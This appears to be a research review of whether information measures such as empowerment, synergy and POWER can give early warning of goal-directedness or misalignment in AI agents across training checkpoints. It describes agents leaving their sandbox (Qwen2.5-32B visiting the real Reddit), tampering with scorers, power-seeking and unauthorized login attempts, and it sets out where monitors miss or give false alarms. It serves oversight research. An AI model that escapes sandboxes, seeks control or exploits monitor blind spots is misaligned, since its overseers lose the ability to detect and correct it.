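Information measures also require the analyst to choose a frame. With R, whether the analyst counts an agent's notes as memory or as sensory input can change the trend as well as the level. Suppose an agent keeps one bit about its task in its internal state at an early checkpoint, but has learned by a later checkpoint to write that bit to a file instead. If the file counts as sensory input, R falls from 1 bit to 0, which suggests that the agent is losing its memory. If the file counts as memory, R stays at 1 bit. Calculating Φ partly solves the boundary problem because it involves searching for the most integrated group of parts, but somebody still has to decide what the parts are. Measures of synergy also depend on which formula the analyst picks.

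Behavioural scores vary in similar ways. A mouse that always makes the single best move has a MEG of 1 bit if the analyst gives it two possible moves, and 2 bits if the analyst gives it four. For a frontier agent, an action could be a whole tool call or each of the hundreds of tokens in it. The test situations matter too. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. Neighbouring checkpoints could easily differ in this way.

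### Fixing the frame in advance

A car's speed also depends on the reference frame, since the car isn't moving relative to its driver. Speed cameras still work because everyone has agreed to measure speed relative to the road. A developer could likewise fix the boundary, the variables, the candidate goals and the test situations before training starts, and use the same ones at every checkpoint.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a reason to think that a measurement of goal-directedness would measure something real. He rejects the view, which he ascribes to Richard Rorty, that patterns are only in the eyes of the beholders. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots that form five black squares. Sending it dot by dot takes 900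 bits. If 1% of the dots have flipped at random, an efficient code can send "five squares" and the corrections in roughly 75 bits. At 25% it takes about 730 bits, and at 50% the code saves nothing.

This criterion applies to goals too. Knowing that a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time saves 0.28 bits per move, or about 250 bits over 900 moves, which is far more than it takes to state the goal. The criterion also rules out the trivial goal of making exactly the moves in a patternless series, because stating that goal takes as many bits as listing the moves. The broken thermostat needs a further comparison, because "always outputs 20°" is a very short description and mentioning a goal doesn't shorten it. A good test therefore has to compare an agent description with the best device description, as Orseau and colleagues do, and not just with random behaviour, as MEG does.

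Fixing the frame helps most if different reasonable frames show the same trend. MacDermott and colleagues provide a small check of this by repeating their random-action experiment on the grid with higher shares of random moves.

| Share of random actions | MEG for the true reward | MEG from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

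The scores differ by a factor of ten or more, but both fall steadily. An alarm based on changes in trend would have given the same result with either. But the two scores did not move together when the researchers widened the goal, so agreement between frames needs to be checked for each kind of change.

A fixed frame can also produce consistent but meaningless results. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which uses a form of empowerment to detect agency, includes control cases to guard against this. One is a system with only one available action, which can look active but controls nothing. In another, the system's moves follow an outside schedule, which an analyst could mistake for choice. An alarm triggered by either case would reflect how the measurement was set up rather than any agency in the system.

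Dennett's reply doesn't settle which goal an agent has, because the same data can contain more than one real pattern. He accepts that creatures with different interests might pick out different ones. "Wants to fix bugs" and "wants to pass the tests" could shorten the description of a coding agent's record equally well. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, defends formal measures because they make the interpretation explicit, but concedes that they show only that behaviour fits some goal, not that the goal is the agent's own. An experimenter who can design new situations could in principle identify the goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent always acts optimally. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language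 models.

Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this. They also draw on Dennett, and say that several interpretations can be valid at once if each predicts well in its own context. They are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions up front and use the measures only in suitable settings. They object to calling the result an objective property of the agent, but a developer who only wants to compare checkpoints doesn't need to make that claim.

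### An alarm without a definition

A developer could look for any number that reliably rises before agents break out of a sandbox or tamper with their scorer, without settling whether it measures goal-directedness. A smoke detector similarly works without a definition of fire, because its makers know from experience that the particles it responds to usually mean something is burning. The trait monitor for emergent misalignment already works like this. Nghiem and colleagues didn't have to settle what honesty is, because they could check their readings against the share of harmful answers.

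This reply avoids the philosophical doubt, but it needs data that nobody has. Makers of smoke detectors can light as many test fires as they need, but a developer looking for a stable correlate of dangerous goal pursuit would need many training runs in which it emerged and many in which it did not, all measured in the same frame. Different mechanisms are also a practical problem, because two models might become dangerous through different internal changes, and a threshold that worked for one could fail for the other.

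Giving up the definition also limits what a developer can learn from the alarm. When it goes off, the developer learns only that the reading resembles earlier ones that preceded trouble. That is reason enough to examine the checkpoint more closely, but the alarm doesn't help with a kind of goal that has never caused trouble before, because there are no earlier readings of that kind to compare with.

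## Whether the signals separate goal-directedness from growing capability

An information-theoretic signal that reliably rises before agents misbehave may only be tracking their capability. Weak agents can't break out of a sandbox, so any measure that grows with capability will tend to rise before the first escape. Because developers already track capability with benchmarks, the signal is worth adding as a warning only if it responds to something benchmark scores leave out.

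### A correlation of 0.72 with no direct link

Suppose a signal correlates 0.9 with capability across a large number of agents. Suppose goal-directedness also correlates 0.8 with capability, because the same training makes agents both skilful and persistent. Even if the signal has no direct link to goal-directedness, the two will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

That would look like a success, since the signal would account for about half of the variation in goal-directedness. But it would be useless for telling equally skilled agents apart. The partial correlation, which removes whatever two quantities share with a third, shows the problem:

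r(S,G | C) = (r_SG − r_SC · r_GC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_GC²)),

where S is the signal, G is goal-directedness and C is capability. Here the top line is 0.72 − 0.72, so the partial correlation is zero. If the signal and goal-directedness had correlated at 0.80 instead, it would be 0.31, which suggests a direct link.

Even a value of 0.31 could appear without a direct link, because benchmarks measure capability imperfectly. If a benchmark score correlates 0.9 with true capability, r_SC falls to 0.81 and r_GC to 0.72, and the formula gives 0.34 even when there is no direct link. Correcting for the score can also remove some of the goal-directedness that researchers are looking for, because the score depends partly on how hard the agent tries.

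If the signal and goal-directedness both rise at every checkpoint of a single training run, their rank correlation is exactly 1, whatever causes each to rise. Researchers would therefore need to compare the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, or compare many runs.

A simple first check is to correlate a signal with general capability across models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* to test whether popular safety benchmarks measure capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the weighted combination on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation, as a general capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, which people had used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Ren and colleagues compare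 this with the correlation of 0.82 between the maths scores on two American college entrance exams. They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would track capability, so a measure needs this check even when there is a plausible argument that it differs from capability.

Nobody seems to have published this check for integrated information or synergy across language models. Passing it would not be enough to show that a signal tracks goal-directedness, because a random number also has a low correlation with capability.

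### Empowerment as a measure of control

The closest test on language agents used empowerment. In the original definition, which Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, extended to continuous settings, the empowerment of a state s is

C(s) = max over p(a) of I(A : S′ | s),

where A is the agent's action, or a short sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that results. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. Roughly, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent facing four doors to four rooms has 2 bits, and an agent whose four doors all open into the same room has none.

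Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Its empowerment is higher in the middle than in the corners, and higher near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up gives the taxi another way to change its environment. A taxi driver would want to go to the same places, although the calculation includes no information about what taxis are for. An agent that always moves to the most empowered state it can reach will therefore seem to be pursuing a goal.

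But this kind of empowerment depends only on the situation, so a beginner and an expert driver at the same street corner have the same empowerment. Its value for a given state would stay the same across checkpoints, however much the agent changed.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore use a version that depends on what the agent actually does. They call it effective empowerment:

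E(π) = average over visited states s_t of I(a_t : s* | s_t),

where π is the agent's policy, a_t is its current action and s* is a state it reaches later. The delay before s* is random, with short delays more likely than long ones. A discount factor γ sets the average delay, and at γ = 0.9 it is nine steps.

An agent in a corridor shows what this rewards. The agent starts in the middle and takes two steps, and the description of its state leaves out its instructions.

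| What the agent does | Information its first step carries about its position after two steps |
|---|---|
| Follows instructions, which say left or right equally often | 1 bit |
| Picks a direction at random at each step | 0.5 bits |
| Always goes right, whatever the instructions | 0 bits |

The obedient agent scores higher than the random one because it keeps going, so its first step predicts where it will end up. This is encouraging because persistence is part of goal-directedness. But the agent that always goes right may be the most single-minded of the three, and it scores zero because its first step never varies. So effective empowerment could fall if an agent dropped its assigned goals for one of its own.

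### Estimating empowerment from text

In a small maze, researchers can estimate empowerment by counting how often each action leads to each later state. Counting fails with text because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states, though they describe the same one. Song and colleagues built an estimator, EELMA, that uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar numbers.

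EELMA then trains a network on a guessing game. The network receives an observation, such as a web page, and a batch of 256 possible later observations, and has to pick the one that really followed. It plays once without knowing the agent's action and once knowing it. After training, its two scores for a later observation o* are approximately

score without the action ≈ log [P(o* | o) / P(o*)],

score with the action ≈ log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o*)].

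Subtracting one from the other removes P(o*) and leaves log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o* | o)]. If knowing the action doubles the probability of the true later observation, the difference is one bit. The average difference over all recorded steps is the estimate of empowerment.

Song and colleagues compared EELMA's estimates with values from direct counting in two text games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi. Across the games' states, the rank correlations between the two were 0.80 to 0.94. EELMA was also more accurate than counting when another model reworded the observations. In the grid, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

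EELMA was less reliable on the puzzle. In one comparison, the true average was 0.295 bits, and EELMA estimated 0.223 from the standard descriptions but only 0.025 from reworded ones. A frontier agent's observations vary far more than descriptions of four disks, and nobody knows the true value to check an estimate against.

### What the scores followed

The main hypothesis of the study is that empowerment is a proxy for an agent's general capability. This is exactly what an alarm for goal-directedness has to exclude. The theory behind the hypothesis says that if rewards are spread evenly over possible outcomes, an agent with high empowerment must also score well on a measure of average reward:

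√E ≤ (β / e) · J,

where J is that measure, the average reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions, and e is Euler's number. The symbol β measures how reliably the agent chooses rewarding actions, much like the reliability setting in maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). So the theorem assumes that the agent pursues its rewards, and can't be used to show that it does.

The text games supported the hypothesis. Empowerment was generally higher in stronger models and in agents that could remember more of their earlier steps. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too. The model's parameters had not changed, so the measure can respond to a change in behaviour alone. But an agent is less able to solve a puzzle without reasoning step by step,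 and the experiment gives no reason to think that it cared less about solving it.

Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. Empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward in three of the four areas, and no clear relationship with it in the fourth, shopping. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two unrelated rankings of four models have a one in six chance of correlating at 0.8 or more. When the researchers pooled all 16 combinations of model and area, the correlation fell to 0.39. Empowerment still tracked reward better than simpler measures did, such as the variety of pages visited, but an alarm threshold set on one website could easily be wrong on another.

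In these comparisons, quick successes earn more reward than slow ones. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 succeeded most often, but its successes took longer than GPT-4o's.

| Model | Reddit tasks completed | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.71 bits |
| GPT-4o mini | 5% | 0.42 bits |

If goal-directedness means sticking with a task until it is done, o3 is arguably the most goal-directed of these three, but it had the lowest score.

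Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the copied website for outside pages, most often on the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking" and treat the extra empowerment as inflation, because visiting those pages didn't help with the task. A safety team might find it useful that the measure rises when an agent leaves its sandbox. But this model seems to have confused the copy with the original, and because the score depended on where the model could go, it would have been just as high if the model had left on purpose.

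Empowerment was also misleading in customer-service tasks. It rose with model size in an airline setting, in line with reward, but in a retail setting, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. They invented tool calls, and each invalid call produced its own error message, so their actions carried a lot of information about what they would read next. An early checkpoint of an agent could easily behave like this. As the agent learned to use its tools properly, its empowerment would fall, even though its skill and goal-directedness might be rising.

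### A valid password

The best evidence for using empowerment as an alarm comes from a version of WebArena where the agent had to log in to a shop's administration pages itself. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Song and colleagues compared the empowerment of individual actions. Typing a valid password averaged 0.154 bits, and typing an invalid one averaged −0.112. (True mutual information can't be negative, but this estimate can.) Typing a valid username also scored higher than typing an invalid one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

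EELMA picked out these moments without any information about what a password was or why a login mattered. A developer could use it to search a long record of mostly ordinary clicks for the steps at which an agent gains access to more of a system, including kinds of access that nobody thought to list.

The result is much weaker as a test of goal-directedness. The measure separated successful attempts from failed ones, but an agent that types a wrong password is trying to get in just as much as one that types the right password. If an agent tried forty wrong passwords on a system it wasn't authorized to access, a safety team would want to know immediately, yet each attempt might score close to zero.

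The agents were also following instructions. Song and colleagues describe the password page as hidden, but in their published prompt they give the agent the page's address and say it contains credentials. They acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and suggest using empowerment as a preliminary screen for influential actions.

### Is control the same as power?

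*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. An agent that pursued almost any long-term goal well enough might therefore gather control along the way.

They doubt that empowerment is the right measure of that control, however. The original version is calculated over a fixed number of steps, and the choice of number is arbitrary. In one of their examples, the result depends on whether the number is odd or even. Empowerment can also miss real differences in freedom. In another example, a traveller has lunch in one of two towns and spends the night in one of two others. On one route, the choice of lunch town determines the overnight town, while on the other the traveller can choose again after lunch. Both routes have two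 possible places at each time, so empowerment is 1 bit at both lunchtime and night, even though the second route allows four different trips and the first only two.

Turner and colleagues propose a measure called POWER, which averages over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

For each reward function R, V*_R is the most reward an agent could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting there, and the factor in front converts the total to the scale of a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and a state with a free choice between two final destinations has 2/3. Turner and colleagues accept that counting whole paths instead of end points could also repair empowerment. Song and colleagues' random delay removes the fixed number of steps, but their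 measure still considers one later state at a time.

POWER also fails to separate goal-directedness from skill. Turner and colleagues define a version for agents that don't always act optimally, and give an example with five possible end states. The agent's POWER is 1/2 while it knows nothing about its world and moves at random, 3/4 once it can reliably reach three of the end states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. The increase comes entirely from learning how the world works, because the calculation averages over every goal the agent might have.

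A goal-directed agent may also have good reason to choose less control. In another of their examples, one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is better for two thirds of reward functions.

### Experiments that hold skill constant

Statistical corrections for capability depend on a good measure of it. A more convincing test would compare systems that are equally capable, or systems where the more capable one is less goal-directed.

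| Comparison | What a signal that tracks only skill would do | Run so far |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with and without an incentive to try | Stay the same | With behavioural scores, but apparently not with information measures |
| Two fine-tuned copies with equal skill and unequal persistence | Stay the same | Apparently not for goal-directedness |
| A strong passive predictor and a weaker agent | Be higher in the predictor | Only indirectly |
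| An untrained network and a trained one | Be higher in the trained one | For Φr, which was lower in the trained one |

A model's incentive to try is the easiest thing to vary, because changing the prompt leaves every parameter unchanged. Everitt and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash motivating and demotivating prompts, which had the clearest effects on the largest sets of blocks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a wider range of encouraging and discouraging prompts, and compares models' self-reported motivation with their task choices, effort and performance. Researchers could repeat either experiment on an open model while computing R or synergy. If either measure stayed flat when the model visibly stopped trying, that measure would not be tracking effort.

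A change in the signal would be harder to interpret, because changing the words in the prompt changes the activations anyway. The researchers would need control prompts that are just as emphatic about something irrelevant. This design also covers only goals that somebody assigns.

Pairs of fine-tuned models could come closer to testing for a goal that no one assigned. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for carrying on after setbacks and the other for stopping at a sensible point, and keep only the pairs that do equally well on separate tests of each skill. Everitt and colleagues leave fine-tuning for goal-directedness to future work. The monitor for emergent misalignment had a similar control, with dangerous and harmless answers to the same prompts. A signal would have to work on pairs that learned persistence in a different way to show that it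 detects persistence and not a quirk of one training recipe. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a convenient score for goal-directedness could help developers train models to have more of it.

A passive predictor models something very well but does not act on it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites work by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict moves, although its training rewarded correct predictions, not winning.

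R could be high or zero for this network, depending on what counts as its sensory input. If the input is only the latest move, the stored board counts as memory and R is high, which would be a false alarm if R were supposed to detect goals. If the input is the whole list of moves, R is zero because the list already determines the board. R would be zero for the same reason for any fact that a language model can work out from the text in front of it. Synergy already looks doubtful as a way to separate goal-directedness from capability, because the synergistic core in Pythia formed while the model was only learning to predict text.

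Untrained networks are a much easier control, and Pae used them to show that a high Φr can come from a network's design. But a measure that passes this test may still respond to any kind of learning.

Everitt and colleagues' correction for capability suggests an experiment that nobody seems to have tried. A developer could measure an agent's empowerment twice at each checkpoint, once during ordinary work and once after telling it to gain as much control over its environment as it can. Suppose the two values are 0.2 and 0.4 bits at one checkpoint and 0.4 and 0.8 at the next. The agent can now gain twice as much control, but it still takes only half of what it can. If the first value then rises to 0.7 while the second stays at 0.8, the agent has started taking control that it used to leave alone. The test would fail if the agent deliberately held back during the second measurement.

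### Behavioural tests and probes face the same question

Most behavioural tests do not separate skill from goal-directedness. MEG gives a clumsy but determined mouse the same score as a skilful but half-hearted one. A goal-drift score can improve because the agent has become more committed or because it has become better at keeping track of a long conversation. Newer models drift much less than older ones on the trading task, and either change could explain this.

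Everitt and colleagues' ratio is the only one of these tests designed to remove the effect of capability. As evidence that it works, they report that the models' scores on the separate skills showed little relation to their goal-directedness. They judged this from plots of eight models, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. A formal check like the one in *Safetywashing* would need many more models.

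Comparing the ratio across checkpoints also requires retesting the separate skills each time. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and an early checkpoint averages 15.5 cm but could average 16 cm if it fully used its skills. Its score is 0.5. A later checkpoint averages 16 cm but could average 17 cm, so its score is still (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. But if the developer reused the old estimate that the agent could average 16 cm, the score would jump to 1, and the alarm would go off because the agent had become better at measuring blocks.

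Probe accuracy has a similar weakness as a signal. As an agent gets better at understanding its surroundings, its activations will probably represent them more clearly, and a probe will locate the goal square more accurately. That improvement would not measure how strongly the agent pursues the goal.

The content that a probe or lens decodes is less closely tied to a model's capability than the decoding accuracy is. Getting better at multiplying 17 by 23 doesn't by itself make "reward" and "bias" appear in a model's activations. But a more capable model may also have learned more about how graders work, so its activations might represent graders even when it has no goal of exploiting them.

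## Whether the signals move before behaviour does, and how often they mislead

No published study seems to have measured lead time for goal-directedness. That would require training runs in which an agent became goal-directed at a known step. The nearest evidence comes from other changes during training, such as a small network suddenly learning to generalise or a chat model turning harmful after narrow fine-tuning. Researchers can tell roughly when these changes in behaviour occur, so they can check whether an internal signal moved first.

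### Synergy before a sudden jump in accuracy

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, seems to stop learning, and much later suddenly starts getting new examples right. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) looked for signs of grokking in the synergy between neurons. They trained small networks on 40% of the possible sums in addition modulo 97, where totals wrap around to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. In each experiment, they trained five copies from different random starts.

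They used a quantity called O-information. For a group Z of n variables, it is

Ω(Z) = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)].

A positive value means that redundancy dominates the group, and a negative value means that synergy does. Three simple groups show how it works.

| Group of three variables | H of all three | H of each one | H of any two | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin flip, written down three times | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
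| Three separate coin flips | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two coin flips and their XOR | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Ω measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so a group with plenty of both can also score zero. To get around this, Clauw and colleagues sorted a network's 250 hidden neurons into 10 clusters, calculated Ω for every combination of clusters, and took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. Clustering is unavoidable even in a network this small, because 250 separate neurons would have about 10⁷⁵ combinations of two or more, compared with 1,013 for 10 clusters.

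Grokking was slow when the researchers used little weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters towards zero during training. They describe five phases in these runs.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Results on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | Poor |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Errors peak |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Errors peak again, slightly |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | Still poor |
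| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Accuracy climbs |

With more weight decay, synergy peaked higher and the network went straight from emergence to decoupling. In both cases, synergy rose before accuracy did. Networks with extremely high weight decay never grokked, and their synergy stayed lower. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy may predict whether grokking will happen, but say that testing this will require more varied models and proper statistics.

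There are good reasons for their caution. The networks that failed had weight decay of 10 or 50, compared with 0.1 or 2 for those that succeeded. Weight decay that strong may stop a network from learning much at all, which would explain the low synergy. A fairer test would compare networks that grok with networks that don't under the same settings. The researchers also rescaled synergy to run from 0 to 1, but a developer watching a live run wouldn't yet know which value corresponds to 1. In the slow runs, synergy rose, fell and rose again before the network's answers changed, so a developer who cancelled the alarm when synergy fell would have done so too early.

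In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas based two predictions on this idea. A network can learn redundant information by adjusting its parameters one at a time. A synergistic rule such as XOR is harder to learn because no single adjustment helps much until several others are in place. They therefore predict that redundancy dominates while a network memorises, and that synergy abruptly takes over when the network starts to generalise. They also predict that penalising synergistic dependencies would delay or prevent generalisation without harming memorisation.

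Researchers could test this by saving checkpoints at short intervals around the jump in many runs. A switch from redundancy to synergy at the jump in nearly all runs would support the prediction, especially if the penalty also had the expected effect. The prediction would fail if the switch came at unrelated times, or if penalised networks still generalised at the usual time.

Riedl and Rosas cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but the two accounts don't match well. In Clauw and colleagues' experiments, synergy was falling and redundancy was rising while accuracy climbed. Even if the prediction were exactly right, the switch would give no early warning, because it would coincide with the jump. And since grokking is the arrival of a skill, even a signal that came well before it would be an early warning of capability, not of goal-directedness.

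### A crossing that happens in every run

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a different signal. It isn't an information measure, but it shares their main attraction, because it comes from a network's internal states alone, without labels. Imagine describing those states with a handful of round clouds that all start in the same place, at the average state. If the clouds are wide, moving them apart doesn't describe the states any better. If they are tight enough, it does. The tipping point is

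β_c = 1 / λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the states in the direction in which they vary most. If that variance is 4, the tipping point is 0.25. The clouds' tightness, β, changes as they adjust to the network, and the signal is the ratio β/β_c. When it passes 1, the network's states have spread out enough to form distinct groups.

Yang tested this on an image model trained on unlabelled pictures for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Two of the versions with a changed training recipe make a useful comparison. Accuracy here means how well the model's own groupings of pictures matched the true categories.

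| Version | Signal departs from the normal run | Accuracy departs | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | – | About 55% |
| One stabilising step removed | Epoch 2 | Epoch 10 | About 25% |
| Smaller batches of pictures | Epoch 2 | Epoch 10 | About 70% |

Eight epochs out of 50 is a decent lead, but the same early departure came before a collapse in one version and an improvement in the other, so a developer who saw it would know only that something was changing. Yang trained just one copy of each version and chose the thresholds for what counted as a departure after seeing the results. Yang says the lead needs testing with many more runs before anyone relies on it.

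The same signal on grokking shows that a long lead can mean little. These networks also learned addition modulo 97, and the step counts are averages over three runs.

| Weight decay | Ratio passes 1 | Network generalises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Step 37 | Step 8,900 |
| 0.3 | Step 36 | Step 38,150 |
| 0 | Step 36 | Not within 50,000 steps |

An alarm at the crossing would have given nearly 9,000 steps of warning in the first row and over 38,000 in the second, but it would have been false in the third. The networks that never generalised ended with the highest ratios. Yang interprets the crossing as the point where a network becomes able to generalise, after which weight decay determines how long it takes. That may be right, and Yang shows that someone who knows the weight decay can estimate when the network will generalise. But every network in the experiment crossed within its first 60 steps,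 so the crossing alone cannot be used to predict which ones will generalise.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a more selective signal, which separated networks that would grok from those that wouldn't 100 to 200 epochs in advance. But when the researchers pooled networks of different sizes by epoch, they saw no clear crossing of the critical value. To see one, they had to align the runs by the moment of grokking, which a developer can't do while a run is still going.

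### A real lead, and ten false alarms out of ten

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scores lead time more carefully than any other paper in this literature, though it is a single-author preprint about very small language models. The event to be forecast is the start of induction, a model's ability to continue a pattern it has seen before. If "Marlowe Finch" appears in a text and "Marlowe" appears again later, a model with induction will predict "Finch". To do this, the model first needs a previous-token head, an attention head that lets each word carry information about the word before it. The alarm goes off when such a head has clearly begun to form.

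Howe trained 30 models with identical settings but different random starts. In all 30, the alarm came before the model learned induction, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run. The models triggered the alarm in almost the same order as they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977).

An alarm based on ordinary training loss had the same correlation of 0.977, but a median lead of only 50 steps. It ranked the models correctly because it detected the change as it happened. A high correlation between a signal and an event is therefore not evidence that the signal gives early warning.

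The lead in steps also varied with the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters move at each step. Halving the rate made the lead 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, so an alarm at step 5,000 would suggest induction at around step 5,950.

To count false alarms, Howe trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm didn't go off in any of the 15. Howe then built a "trap" language in which knowing the previous word was useful for a reason other than induction. In this language, the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction.

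Memory has many uses besides pursuing a goal, so an alarm based on the representation measure R would probably be in the same position from the start as Howe's alarm in the trap language.

Howe fixed the problem by also requiring copying to improve slightly before the alarm went off. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked models and had a median lead of 1,900 steps in models that learned induction. The best alarm in the study therefore relied partly on behaviour. It also relied on knowing how induction works, and nobody knows the equivalent precursor for an agent's goals.

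In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, a label-free signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it gave false alarms, and it turned out to have been detecting mostly the experimenters' changes to the training, not the approach of grokking. A second forecaster, which combined several signals, gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms. It lost that lead when the training recipe changed, and frontier developers change their recipes all the time.

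Howe also looked for the same sequence in publicly released models, including Pythia, the family in which other researchers saw a synergistic core form. In Pythia, the previous-token head was present one saved checkpoint before induction appeared, but the checkpoints are too far apart to tell how long the warning was.

### Signals of misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is closer to a change of goals than grokking or induction, because it changes what a model is inclined to do. Some researchers have reported that it arrives suddenly and leaves a detectable trace inside the network. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce two such traces that Edward Turner and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order.

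One of the marks is a spike in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes on the parameters at each step. The other is a sharp turn in the parameters' path. To detect a turn, the researchers took the parameters' position at a given step and compared the direction to their position five steps earlier with the direction to their position five steps later. On a straight path these directions are opposite and the score is −1, while a complete reversal scores +1.

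Rao and colleagues saw a spike in both the gradient norm and the turning score at around step 200 of the first round, but they considered the gradient norm spike spurious, and the turning score spike did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds, the turning score went up and down whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A developer using either signal would have had false alarms and missed real changes.

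The behavioural results also misled the researchers at first. After about 40 examples of safe advice, the model seemed aligned again, and it stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They used one base model and mainly one dataset, so the earlier reports may still be right about the models they studied, but the results show that neither signal can be assumed to carry over to a new training run.

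Nghiem and colleagues had far better results with their trait monitor, although it rarely gave advance warning. That makes sense, because they fitted it to predict the share of misaligned answers at the same checkpoint. Researchers could instead fit it to the share 50 steps later, which would test more directly whether the activations contain any advance warning.

The monitor's accuracy also depended on knowing what to look for. The table compares it with three alternatives on the same checkpoints.

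| What the monitor tracked | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Seven traits relevant to alignment | 1.8% |
| The overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% |
| Seven traits of style, such as humour and formality | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |

Of the alternatives, the overall size of the change is most like an information measure, because neither depends on what the change is about. It had the same 2.0% false alarm rate as the seven alignment traits but missed about thirteen times as many dangerous checkpoints.

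Nghiem and colleagues also needed examples of dangerous training to calibrate the monitor. When they left out the harmful-advice datasets, it missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme sports data, the only remaining set that had made every model misaligned, it missed 68%. The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint on a larger Qwen model it had not been calibrated for, and recalibration reduced this to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, even after recalibration.

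### Two onsets in 200 checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves 200 checkpoints of an agent, and at two of them the agent has just begun to pursue a goal it wasn't assigned. Suppose also that an alarm catches 90% of such onsets and goes off at 5% of the other checkpoints. On average, it will give 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alarms and 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms (1.8 out of 11.7) will be true.

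A lower false alarm rate helps a lot, but only if the developer knows the rate. Nghiem and colleagues estimate it at 2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 4.4%. Here is what those rates would mean for the same 200 checkpoints if the alarm still caught 90% of onsets.

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
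| 4.4% | 1.8 | 8.7 | 17% |
| 2.0% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 0.4% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 69% |

So even one of the best-tested monitors available could be right about one alarm in six or two in three.

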